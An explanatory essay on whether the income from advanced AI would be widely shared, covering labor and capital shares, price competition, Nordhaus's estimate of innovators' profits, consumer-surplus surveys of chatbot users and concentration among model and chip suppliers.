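# Would the economic gains from advanced AI be widely shared if it caused no catastrophe?

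## What the question asks and the two main answers

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do all or nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people. If it arrives, the economy could produce far more, and economists and investors disagree about who would receive the extra income. Some expect competition between suppliers and the ordinary gains from trade to bring workers and the public cheaper goods and better pay. Others expect most of the income to go to whoever owns the AI systems and the machines they run on. This dispute is separate from the questions of how soon AGI will come and whether people can keep it safe, although writers often conflate them.

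### What both sides assume

The dispute makes sense only if AI becomes highly capable without causing a catastrophe such as human extinction, a seizure of power or an economic collapse. It also depends on people owning the AI systems, directly or through companies, pension funds and governments, on the systems owning nothing themselves, and on courts still enforcing property law, including the state's power to tax.

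"Highly capable" covers a wide range of AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) distinguishes three stages. In the first, people use AI as a tool. In the second, a transition, machines do some essential tasks alone while others still need a person. In the third, full automation, machines can do every task that production needs, and output can grow without more human work. An argument about wages can hold at one stage and fail at the next, so it helps to check which stage each claim is about.

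Some writers doubt the question's conditions. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, finds it odd that AI would acquire such abilities and yet stay under human control and under property law as understood in 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, lists assumptions that economists writing about this future tend to leave unstated: humans survive, they remain the main holders of capital, they can still invest sensibly in a world of minds much stronger than their own, and governments can collect the taxes they levy. He thinks such a world implausible but accepts it for the sake of argument, as anyone discussing wages and prices after AGI must. He expects that if AI systems or a small group of people gained control, they would decide what happened next, and economic reasoning about wages would add little.

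### The economic terms

Production uses labor, which is human work, and capital, which is everything else that is productive, such as machines, buildings, software, and chips. Compute, the computing power that AI runs on, counts as capital. The labor share is the fraction of total income that pays for work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. The two shares add up to 100% (Albrecht 2026, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*), so one can rise only if the other falls.

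The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. Suppose a bakery with five bakers would take in an extra $200 a day, after paying for flour but before paying wages, if it hired a sixth. A baker's marginal product is then worth $200 a day. In a competitive labor market, the bakery can't pay much less than that for long, because another bakery would offer more. Marginal product is different from output per worker. A new self-running oven might double the bread per baker while leaving a sixth baker almost nothing to do.

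A worker's real wage is what an hour's pay can buy. If pay halves while prices fall by three quarters, the real wage doubles.

Whether capital's share of income rises or falls as machines accumulate depends on how easily firms can swap capital for labor, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. In an example of Albrecht's, wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment relative to labor. Spending on equipment then grows by about 9% relative to spending on wages, so the capital share rises. If firms had added only 5% more equipment, the capital share would have fallen. Economists call capital and labor gross substitutes when the elasticity is above one, as in the first case, and gross complements when it is below one, as in the second. Albrecht notes that most estimates for past economies are well below one, which is why many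 economists think capital accumulation has corrected itself. Returns fell as machines multiplied, so the owners' share did not keep rising.

Economists use "rent" to mean income above the minimum needed to bring a resource or product to market. A landowner beside a new data center may collect it because nobody can make more land there. A software firm may collect it because rivals cannot copy its product and buyers have no alternative. New competitors can reduce the software firm's rent, but they don't reduce the landowner's and may increase it.

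### Four channels by which gains reach a person

The gains from advanced AI can reach people through lower prices, higher wages, or higher returns on assets they own, such as shares, a pension fund or land. The state can also tax the gains and distribute them as cash or services.

People rely on these channels to very different degrees. A nurse with no savings depends on wages and prices. Wages hardly affect a retired engineer living off an invested pension, except through the taxes that pay for her health care. Someone who can neither work nor draw on savings depends on transfers from the state or relatives.

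Lower prices make an income go further, but unlike wages, assets and transfers, they don't provide one. A person with no income gains nothing from cheaper goods unless the price falls to zero, as it has for the free versions of today's chatbots. Growiec and colleagues calculate a country's disposable income as the sum of wages, income from physical capital, income from AI services and transfers, after taxes and after subtracting what goes to foreign owners. Prices aren't a separate item because income is already measured by what it can buy. The subtraction for foreign owners matters to most of the world, because a country's output can grow while much of the income goes abroad if it rents its AI and robots from other countries.

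### Three senses of "widely shared"

People who say the gains would be widely shared can mean at least three things. One is that everyone can buy more than before. Another is that most people's incomes grow as fast as total output. A third is that inequality does not rise on a measure such as the Gini coefficient. This coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything.

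These do not always go together. Everyone can gain while inequality rises sharply. Inequality can also rise when most people, including the typical household, keep pace but a poor minority falls behind, and it can hold steady while everyone gets poorer.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. In an economy with an output of 100 and a labor share of 60%, wages total 60. The 60% is a round number; Fortune (2026) reported an American labor share of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the government's series began in 1947. If AI cuts the labor share to 10% and the number of workers stays fixed, the effect on workers depends on how much output grows, with output and wages both measured by what they can buy.

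| | Output | Labor share | Total wages | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Large growth | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| Smaller growth | 300 | 10% | 30 | 270 |

With large growth, total wages rise by two thirds, even though labor's share of output has collapsed. With smaller growth, total wages halve while the economy triples. When the labor share falls to a sixth of its old level, output has to grow more than sixfold, from 100 to above 600, before total wages rise. Wages fall far behind output in both cases. To keep pace in the large-growth case, workers would need total wages of 600, or would have to receive the missing 500 as owners or through transfers.

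The other channels can change these results substantially. If the state taxed away one ninth of the owners' income and paid it to workers, workers would have 200 instead of 100 in the large-growth case. In the smaller-growth case they would have 60, the same as they started with. This assumes that the tax does not shrink output, which economists dispute. If every worker already held an equal share of the capital, the fall in the labor share would change where people's income came from but leave its distribution much the same.

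Totals also hide differences among workers. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy with several kinds of labor. In their model, wages fall outright for workers whom AI can replace, because they compete with AI for jobs and its price holds down their pay. Wages rise in line with GDP for workers in final-goods production, and faster than GDP for workers whose skills complement AI.

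Wages are only one part of income, so pay gaps between workers can narrow while society becomes more unequal. The economist and politician Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, expects that AI could have this effect because it raises the return on wealth. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), who study how AI could affect the US federal budget, also treat faster productivity growth, wider income inequality, job displacement and a larger share of income going to capital as separate developments, and build scenarios from different combinations of them.

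Part of the disagreement is about values, which modeling can't settle. Thompson wonders whether it matters who owns the robots if every material desire is met. thezvi would happily accept a thousandfold rise in his own wealth even if other people owned galaxies. He does grant one good reason to worry about extreme inequality, which is that great wealth tends to turn into political power.

### The argument for wide sharing

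The optimistic argument, in its full form, has four premises.

1. Many suppliers of AI, and of goods made with it, compete for buyers.
2. Competition pushes prices down toward marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, and AI makes that cost low.
3. People keep a comparative advantage in some tasks, and so keep paid work.
4. Wages rise with productivity.

If all four premises hold, people earn more and each dollar buys more, without the state redistributing anything. The premise about comparative advantage is the least intuitive. A person has a comparative advantage over an AI system in a task when the person's opportunity cost is lower, meaning that the person gives up less valuable work to do it. Even if an AI system were better than people at every task, it could be more valuable to use it for some tasks and leave others to people.

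The best-known popular statement of this side is by Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He has a financial stake in the outcome. TIME, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that his fund invested in 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten others in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) starts from the premise that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people", then discusses jobs and inequality in turn.

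On jobs, Andreessen accuses pessimists of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do is lost to people. He argues that technology lets firms produce more with less, which lowers prices and leaves buyers with money to spend on other things. That new demand creates new products and industries, which hire the displaced workers. He says pay also rises, because the market sets it by a worker's marginal productivity and better technology makes workers more productive. If their current employer won't pay them for the difference, a rival will. His argument relies mainly on unlimited demand, rather than on comparative advantage, which an economist might use to defend continued employment.

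He applies the same reasoning to the extreme case in which machines replace all existing human labor. Productivity would then soar, prices would drop to "virtually zero", and entrepreneurs would employ as many people and as much AI as they could to meet an explosion of new demand. If AI took those jobs too, the cycle would start again.

On inequality, Andreessen disputes the claim, which he traces to Karl Marx, that the owners of AI would keep the rewards. He argues that an owner who keeps a technology to himself earns little from it, and does best by selling it to the largest possible market, which is the whole world. His example is the carmaker Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and used the proceeds to develop cheaper models, making Elon Musk the richest man in the world in the process. Citing a summary of work by the economist William Nordhaus, he concludes that customers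 end up with most of the value that a technology generates. His condition is that the companies that build AI "have to function in a free market". He blames existing inequality on housing, education and health care, where he thinks governments hold new technology back.

His firm still makes a similar argument. In May 2026 David George, a general partner there, called the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy". According to Fortune (2026), his main argument was that such predictions commit the lump-of-labor fallacy.

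### The argument for concentration

The pessimistic argument also has four premises.

1. AI replaces labor: capital can do the tasks that people now do for pay.
2. Income therefore shifts from labor to capital.
3. A small part of the population owns most of the capital.
4. Nothing corrects the shift, neither market forces that pull wages back up nor taxes and transfers.

It follows that most of the income from AI goes to a small group of owners. The best-known version of this argument is Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, and Growiec and colleagues give one of the most explicit. Growiec and colleagues observe that human labor is naturally spread fairly evenly, since everyone has one brain and skills vary only within limits. But a person can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to heirs. Ownership of AI is even more concentrated, since only a few companies can pay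 to train frontier models.

Growiec and colleagues derive rising inequality from this without assuming that the rich get any better at getting richer. They hold the inequality within each kind of income constant. As AI improves, income moves from the most evenly distributed source to the least evenly distributed ones, so overall inequality rises. In their analysis, the physical capital that AI needs to act on the world, such as compute and robots, gains the most, and its share of income rises gradually toward 100%.

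Others hold weaker versions. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, predicts slower wage growth and perhaps falling real wages, but not mass unemployment. He points to the flow of investment into data centers, which absorb enormous amounts of capital and employ few people. He also warns that dividing people into workers and capitalists is much too simple, because neither group is uniform. Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, but argues that a rising share need not reach 100%. It might climb from 30% to 70% and stop there, in which case most income would go to owners but labor would still receive 30%.

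### Where the two arguments conflict

The two sets of premises conflict on fewer points than the tone of the debate suggests. For example, competition between suppliers is compatible with every premise of the argument for concentration. In a competitive market, each input earns its marginal product, so if capital does nearly all the producing, its owners receive nearly all the income even when no firm has any power over prices. Growiec and colleagues leave market structure open and assume only that each input's pay roughly follows its contribution. Monopoly rents would add to the owners' income, but the argument holds without them.

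Whether people can keep paid work while AI replaces labor depends on what "replaces" means. If it means only that machines can do any task a person does, people could still find employers, though neither list determines how much they would earn. If it means that no employer would have any reason to pay a person, then nobody keeps a job and the two premises cannot both be true.

The premises that conflict most directly are that wages rise and that income shifts to capital, and whether they contradict each other again depends on the wording. Labor's share of income equals the average wage divided by output per worker. If wages rise exactly as fast as output per worker, labor's share cannot fall, so the premises contradict each other. If wages rise more slowly, both are true, as in the case above where output reaches 1,000 and wages 100. Andreessen ties pay to the worker's marginal productivity,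 which need not follow output per worker, as the bakery with the self-running oven shows.

The pessimists' conclusion depends on governments not redistributing the gains. Someone could accept that AI will replace labor, that income will shift to capital and that few people own capital, and still expect wide sharing because governments will redistribute. thezvi expects "massive wealth redistribution" if meaningful democratic control survives. The optimists' premises concern markets and do not mention redistribution.

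Andreessen has since offered a version of his argument that drops the premises about work and wages. Burleigh (2025), in *Billionaire investor Marc Andreessen says AI destroying jobs and making everyone poor*, reported that in 2025 he called mass impoverishment a fallacy and said that even if AI did destroy all the jobs, prices would collapse, and things that once cost $100 would sell for a penny. He has also written on social media that a world in which AI makes wages crash is "logically, necessarily" one in which the prices of goods and services crash to near zero, a remark that Landymore treated with some scorn in *Top AI Investor Says Goal Is to Crash Human Wages*. This version relies only on falling prices. A drop from $100 to a penny is a factor of 10,000, so for goods that became cheaper at that rate, a person whose yearly income fell from $50,000 to $5 could buy as much as before.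 That person could buy more than before with any income above $5, but nothing with no income at all.

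## How competition passes gains to buyers through lower prices

When AI lowers the cost of supplying a product, the seller can keep the saving as profit or pass it on to buyers through a lower price. The argument that the gains would be widely shared depends on competition forcing sellers to pass on most of the saving.

### How rivals push a price down

Suppose translating a document costs every translation firm $40, the going price is also $40, and AI then cuts the cost to $10. At the old price, each firm now makes $30 per document. A firm that charges $38 makes slightly less per document but earns more in total because it takes customers from its rivals, who have to match its price or lose their business. Firms have the same reason to undercut each other until the price reaches $10, below which they would lose money on each sale. Buyers therefore end up with the full $30 saving, even though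 no firm wants to give it away.

Competition lowers prices only if more than one firm has the cheaper method, buyers can compare offers and switch, and the firms don't agree to keep prices high. Firms also need room to expand. If chips are so scarce that no firm can serve more customers, a firm gains nothing by undercutting its rivals, and the price stays high until someone builds more capacity. Where AI reaches people through another business, as when an accountant uses it to prepare tax returns, both the AI companies and the accountants must face competition for the savings to reach clients.

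Marginal cost also leaves out what a company spends before its first sale. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a company that charged only the marginal cost of each answer would never recover its training costs. Prices therefore have to stay somewhat above marginal cost, and lasting market power could keep them far above it. The example below ignores training costs. It uses "cost" to include an ordinary return on the equipment a firm uses, and "profit" to mean anything earned above that cost.

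### What buyers gain

Economists measure buyers' gain by consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they do pay, added up over every unit sold. Someone who would have paid $70 for a translation and gets it for $40 has a surplus of $30. If the price falls to $10, her surplus rises to $60. Another customer, who would pay at most $25, buys nothing at $40 but gets a surplus of $15 at $10.

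Consumer surplus is different from revenue, profit and income. Revenue is the total buyers pay, which is the price times the number of units sold. Profit is what sellers have left after costs. Income is money a person receives, such as wages, dividends or a pension. Consumer surplus isn't money received, so the customer with $60 of surplus can't pay her rent with it, although the lower price does leave her $30 that she would otherwise have spent on the translation. Surplus also depends on what people can pay, so a poor person who badly needs a product but could find only $5 for it adds at most $5 to the total.

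### An example with and without competition

Let demand for a product be Q = 100 − P, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units buyers want at that price. The first unit is worth almost $100 to somebody, and each further unit is worth a dollar less. The old method of production costs $40 a unit and sellers compete, so the price is $40 and buyers take 60 units. On a graph, their surplus is the triangle between the demand line and the price. It is 60 units wide and $60 high, so its area is 60 × 60 / 2 = $1,800.

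AI then cuts the cost to 10. If many sellers have AI, the price falls to 10, buyers take 90 units, and their surplus is 90 × 90 / 2 = 4,050. They gain 2,250, of which 1,800 is the saving of 30 on each of the 60 units they were already buying and 450 is the surplus on the 30 extra units.

Now suppose that one company owns the AI and doesn't share it. Its rivals can still use the old method, so it loses its customers if it charges more than 40. Without rivals, it would charge 55, which maximizes its profit of (P − 10) × (100 − P), and it earns less the further its price falls below that. It therefore charges just under 40, sells about 60 units and makes about 30 on each, for a total profit of roughly 1,800. Buyers pay almost as much as before, so they gain almost nothing.

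| | Old method | AI, many sellers | AI, one owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40 | 10 | just under 40 |
| Units sold | 60 | 90 | about 60 |
| Revenue | 2,400 | 900 | about 2,400 |
| Profit | 0 | 0 | about 1,800 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,800 | 4,050 | about 1,800 |

Most of what buyers lose to the sole owner becomes the owner's profit. Nobody gets the other 450, because the company never makes 30 units that buyers value at more than the 10 each would cost to make.

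In the revenue row, buyers' spending falls from 2,400 under the old method to 900 with AI and many sellers. All of the 2,400 went to the people who did the work or owned the equipment. If most of it was wages, workers in this trade have lost most of what they earned from it, while the gain of 2,250 goes to everyone who buys the product. Buyers can spend the 1,500 they save on other things, but the example doesn't determine whether that money goes to workers or to the owners of more machines. If AI does the work, most of the remaining 900 goes to the owners of chips, power plants and buildings.

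### How much innovators have kept in the past

Most markets lie somewhere between the two cases. The standard estimate of where they lie comes from Nordhaus, the economist whose work Andreessen relies on. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) examines what fraction of the gains from new technology went to innovators in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Nordhaus defines Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, as profits from innovation above the normal return on investment and risk.

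In his model, the price after an innovation lies between the new cost and the old one:

P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁)

Here C₀ is the old cost, C₁ is the new cost, and α is the fraction of the saving that the innovator keeps. In the example above, the price is 10 under competition (α = 0) and 40 under a sole owner (α = 1). The fraction shrinks over time as patents expire, rivals copy the idea and better products appear.

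No statistical agency records these profits separately, so Nordhaus inferred them from how profit margins move with productivity. If innovators keep much of the value they create, margins should be clearly wider when productivity is growing fast. He used official data for American business outside farming. He measured the margin as income from property divided by total costs and compared it with growth in multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and capital don't explain.

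In one of his eight versions of the calculation, an extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with about 0.39 percentage points of extra margin. But the margin in any year includes remaining profits from earlier innovations, so he needed to know how fast those profits fade. He assumed 20% a year, which fits data on how long firms keep renewing their patents. Multiplying 0.39 by 0.2 gives an innovator's share of 7.8% in the first year. Across the eight versions, this share ranges from about 6% to 10%, and his central figure is 7%.

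In the example, if the innovator's share of the saving were 7% in the first year, the price would be 12.10. After five years of decay, the share would be 2.6% and the price about 10.77. Buyers benefit from the saving for as long as anyone uses the method, while the innovator's share shrinks. The innovator's share over the life of the innovation is therefore well below 7%. Nordhaus puts it at 2.2%, and his other estimates run from 1.3% to 3.3%.

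That figure excludes the normal return on innovation, so a company that spends $1 billion on research and earns the usual return counts as having captured nothing. It also excludes ordinary income from factories, offices and machines, which is most of what owners of capital receive. Schumpeterian profits were only 3.8% of corporate profits over the period. Innovators could therefore capture 2% of the gains from AI in an economy where most of the income goes to capital.

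The estimate has other gaps. Nordhaus excluded farming because land makes up so much of its capital. He couldn't separate the effects of American inventions from those of foreign ones. He assumed the decay rate, and he dropped a version of the model that tracked year-to-year changes after it produced negative decay rates. The average also covers very different industries. He notes that drug companies appear to keep a substantial part of the value of new products, whereas farm productivity grew very fast without making farmers or farm equipment makers especially profitable.

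### Whether the past average would hold for AI

Some of this reasoning carries over to AI. Innovators lost their advantage because others imitated them, and imitation can happen whether a technology replaces workers or helps them. Nordhaus applied his estimate to the dot-com boom. The value of "new economy" companies had risen by nearly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which made sense only if they would keep a very large share of the value they created. With a 7% share, he could justify a rise of about $410 billion.

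He gave two main reasons why those companies would keep so little. New firms could enter the business easily, and information is expensive to produce but cheap to reproduce. The point about information costs applies to a trained AI model about as well as it did to an online encyclopedia. Easy entry is more doubtful for AI, since training a frontier model takes far more money than starting a website.

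A bigger difficulty is that Nordhaus's 2.2% figure describes how innovators and everyone else divided the gains when most people lived on wages. A family that bought a cheaper washing machine in 1960 paid for it out of somebody's earnings. Nordhaus didn't need to ask where buyers got their money, and his data contain no period in which machines replaced most workers.

If AI companies keep only about 2% of the gains, nearly all the rest goes to buyers, mostly those who buy the most. That group includes most people while most earn decent wages, but it could be mainly the owners of capital if wages fell a long way. So the study is good evidence against the claim Andreessen was disputing, that inventors keep whatever they create, but much weaker evidence about how workers would fare.

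### What users say chatbots are worth

Researchers have begun to measure consumer surplus from AI directly. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab working paper, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,491 American users of generative AI in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. About three quarters of the second group had no paid subscription, so their spending is a poor measure of what the tools are worth to them.

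The researchers asked each person whether they would give up all tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month, starting the next morning, in return for one sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse at each amount traces out a demand curve, like the line in the example above. The median value is the sum that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve, which the researchers cut off at $500. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by 12 months gives the yearly surplus.

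| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Users in the United States | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

(The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in places, without explaining the difference.)

The mean is more than ten times the median because a minority of users value the tools very highly. In March 2026, half of users would have given them up for a month for about the price of a sandwich and a coffee, but 12% would have refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, that 12% would account for about $60 of the $124.50 mean. If every user valued the tools at the median, the yearly total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The mean is the right average for calculating the total, but the median is closer to what a typical user gets.

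Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that frequency of use best predicted a person's valuation, followed by use at work. Valuations were only weakly connected with income, and the study detected no connection with having a college degree, so the high values aren't simply those of the rich.

All of these figures come from hypothetical questions about money, which people often answer differently from real ones. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The researchers argue that the amount people would accept is the right measure of their loss because they already have the tools. The respondents came from an online survey panel and may be keener on technology than most people. Other choices push the estimate down. The $500 limit trims the highest valuations, and the loss from a year without AI might be more than twelve times the loss from a month without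 it. The growth between the two surveys is probably more reliable than either total, because both surveys share most of these biases.

### Comparing the surplus with revenue

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers capture most of the gains, since $172 billion is about twelve times the $14.2 billion they give as 2025 revenue from generative AI. The conclusion may be right, but this comparison supports it poorly. They describe the $14.2 billion as the worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, excluding sales to businesses, but their source is a forecast by the research firm Gartner (2025) of all spending on generative AI models, including spending by organizations. A year later, Gartner (2026) put the 2025 total at about $13 billion and forecast about $28 billion for 2026.

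Gartner's category also leaves out some of what the AI companies sell. OpenAI alone had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic had nearly $4.6 billion, according to its share prospectus, as reported by Reuters and cited by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

Revenue has since grown enormously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026, using a figure from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* also cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market.

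These annualized figures scale up sales from a shorter period to a full year, and the companies count sales differently. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. This is why Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected OpenAI's figure from $70 billion to $50 billion. By the end of October, Anthropic was reporting about $81 billion using its own method, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

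Comparing the $172 billion surplus with $100 billion in revenue would be just as misleading. The surplus belongs to individual Americans, most of whom use free versions, while the revenue comes from the whole world, and much of it from businesses. Axios (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI to its corporate customers. The $172 billion leaves out most of what those businesses and their own customers gain from AI. The ratio of twelve to one has the same problem and is now also out of date. A proper comparison would require a figure for what American consumers spend on chatbots, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that no reliable figure exists for the United States alone.

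Revenue overstates what sellers gain, because they have costs to pay. Nordhaus, whom the Stanford researchers cite in support, compared the gains from innovation with profit. By that standard buyers did even better, since OpenAI lost $21 billion in 2025. But when a company loses money, its investors are paying part of the cost of serving its customers, and some of the users' surplus will disappear if prices rise to cover that cost. This reliance on investors may already be easing. Anthropic has reportedly told investors that it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, although Mills points out that the figure leaves out what it pays its staff in shares.

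### People with little income, and the price of land

The main objection to relying on lower prices is that they help only people who have money to spend, and that some of the most important prices may not fall. AI could make translation almost free, for example, but land in city centers may stay expensive because AI can't create more of it.

Suppose someone's income falls from $50,000 to $5 while prices fall 10,000-fold, as in Andreessen's prediction, but her $15,000 annual rent stays the same. Her other purchases, which used to cost $35,000, now cost $3.50, so she needs $15,003.50 a year to live as she did before. Her $5 covers the other purchases but not the rent.

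Even if she keeps her $50,000, she may not keep the whole gain. She and her neighbors each have nearly $35,000 to spare. If they all want a bigger home in the same district, they will bid up rents, and part of the saving will go to landlords.

Defenders of the price argument can accept the arithmetic and still reply that cheap goods make the remaining problem much smaller, because income doesn't have to come from a wage. Giving her the same standard of living without a job would once have cost a government $50,000 a year. It would now cost about $15,000, though the government would still have to choose to pay it.

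They can also reply that the supply of housing is less fixed than the supply of land. Part of her rent pays for construction and repairs, which AI and robots could make cheaper. If that part fell by half, from $8,000 to $4,000, her rent would drop from $15,000 to $11,000. Taller buildings would divide the cost of each site among more homes, where the rules allow them. Cheap driverless transport might make distant places better substitutes for central ones. But none of this would create more sites in the center, and if people grow richer, they may pay more for them. Someone whose wage held up would be disappointed to pay more but could still manage. If wages fell to the cost of running a machine that does the same work, she might be unable to afford even $11,000.

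## Whether the supply of AI would stay competitive, and what happens if it does not

Competition passes savings on to buyers only while several firms can supply AI of similar quality. Such competition may be hard to sustain because a leading model costs a great deal to build and comparatively little to run.

### What pushes AI toward few suppliers

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, distinguish three costs: pre-training a general-purpose model, adapting it to particular uses, and running it to answer customers' requests. Pre-training is the large fixed cost. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power alone used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and spending on training compute had been growing about threefold a year. If two companies spend the same amount on pre-training, the one with ten times as many customers spends a tenth as much per customer,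 which is an economy of scale. It can also sell the same model to programmers, travel agents and hospitals.

Rising training costs reduce the number of companies that a market of a given size can support. Suppose customers pay AI companies $100 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each company must spend $10 billion a year on training to keep up. The market can then support ten companies. If each company's training costs rise ninefold, to $90 billion, it can support only one, but if the $100 billion also rises ninefold, it can still support ten. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would grow faster. Since they wrote, the leading labs' revenue has grown enormously, which has left room for several of them.

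A newcomer also needs chips, engineers and data. Engineers prefer to work where there is plenty of compute, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them. The main survey on data, Gans's *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), separates the market for training data, the examples from which a model learns, from the market for input data, the facts about a particular case that it needs to make a prediction. A hospital's archive of old scans is training data, and today's scan of a new patient is input data. Korinek and Vipra report Gans's view that training data mainly affects whether a firm can enter a market, while input data affects the cost and quality of what existing firms offer. Gans concludes that much depends on whether firms can trade data. If a startup can buy access to the hospital's scans, the incumbent that already has them loses much of its advantage.

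Data can also reinforce a lead, since a popular product generates more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. This loop helped create dominant firms in internet search and social media. Korinek and Vipra consider it weaker for language models, whose quality depends mostly on other things, and Gans shows that a lagging firm can catch up if extra data soon adds little. Goldstein and Salib (Minnesota Law Review, 2026) argue that AI companies now compete to build the best virtual environments in which models can learn by doing, rather than to collect the most data. That would help a newcomer with little data, but only if it could afford the compute to run those environments.

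Labs use their own models to write code and do research, so the lab with the best model may build the next one faster than its rivals can. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. Search engines never had one, and it is the most worrying force toward monopoly in a world with AGI. Whether it produces a monopoly depends on how quickly further progress becomes harder. If the difficulty rises slowly, the leader pulls away. But if each advance takes far more effort than the last, the leader's better tools may only offset the difficulty, and followers can catch up by copying what the leader has already found.

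### What keeps rivals in the market

So far, followers have caught up quickly. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Pricing looked close to Bertrand competition, in which firms undercut each other until the price falls to cost, as the translation firms did.

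Open-weight models add to the pressure because anyone may download them. Any firm with enough chips can run one for customers, and the developer can't stop these firms from competing on price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied this trade using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Some open-weight models had more than 20 competing providers. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores.

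Most buyers still paid for closed models. Open-weight models accounted for less than 30% of tokens, the fragments of text by which companies measure and bill use. Nagle and Yue (2025) similarly found that closed models took about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter, at an average of six times the price of open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues infer that closed models have qualities that test scores don't measure. A cheap open-weight model therefore limits what a closed lab can charge, but the lab can still charge more than the open-weight price. If an open-weight model does a job for $1 and a customer thinks the closed model's work is worth $3 more, the closed lab can charge almost $4.

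How long that premium lasts depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models on sale, so a lab can charge extra for a given ability for about that long. After that, it needs a new advance to justify its price.

In its June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Eight of them, up from two roughly three years earlier, had a model on what it calls the AI economic frontier, meaning that no other model offered the same quality for less. The eight therefore include makers of cheap, weaker models as well as the labs with the most capable ones. Firms rarely stayed on the frontier for more than a few months.

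The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The index measures the price per token, but buyers care more about the price of a finished task. AI agents, which carry out long jobs in many steps, use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. If the price per token falls by 80% but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. The OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI could rise for this reason. However, the buyer may get much more for the money if the agent completes a job that the chatbot could only advise on.

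Turnover among the market leaders is better evidence of competition than falling prices, because even a monopolist usually lowers its price when its costs fall. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025, and that a leading model usually kept first place for only a few months. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, and Nagle and Yue put its share of the whole market at just under 1%. Large companies that have built a model into their own software may switch less readily. More than half of the firms Demirer and colleagues studied used only one model in a given month, and most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to one.

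Competition this fierce may also be temporary. Korinek and Vipra note that many digital platforms lost money for years while they fought for customers, until one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Investors paid for the losses because each hoped to back a survivor. If the AI companies now losing money are following the same plan, today's low prices won't last. But AI models have weaker network effects than social media does. A chatbot is hardly more useful to someone because her friends use it too, so she has less reason to stay if it becomes expensive.

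### Rents in chips and cloud computing

Competition among model developers doesn't guarantee low prices if they all depend on a supplier with market power. One company designs the chips used for AI, another may own the data center and rent out computing time, and a third trains the model.

The chip layer is by far the most profitable. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, earned net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its gross margin was 74.8%, so it sold its products for about four times what they cost to make and deliver. Nvidia expected operating expenses, which include research, to be only about $11 billion in the following quarter, on revenue of about $130 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up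 103% YoY* (2026). It also expected its gross margin to slip to 71–72%.

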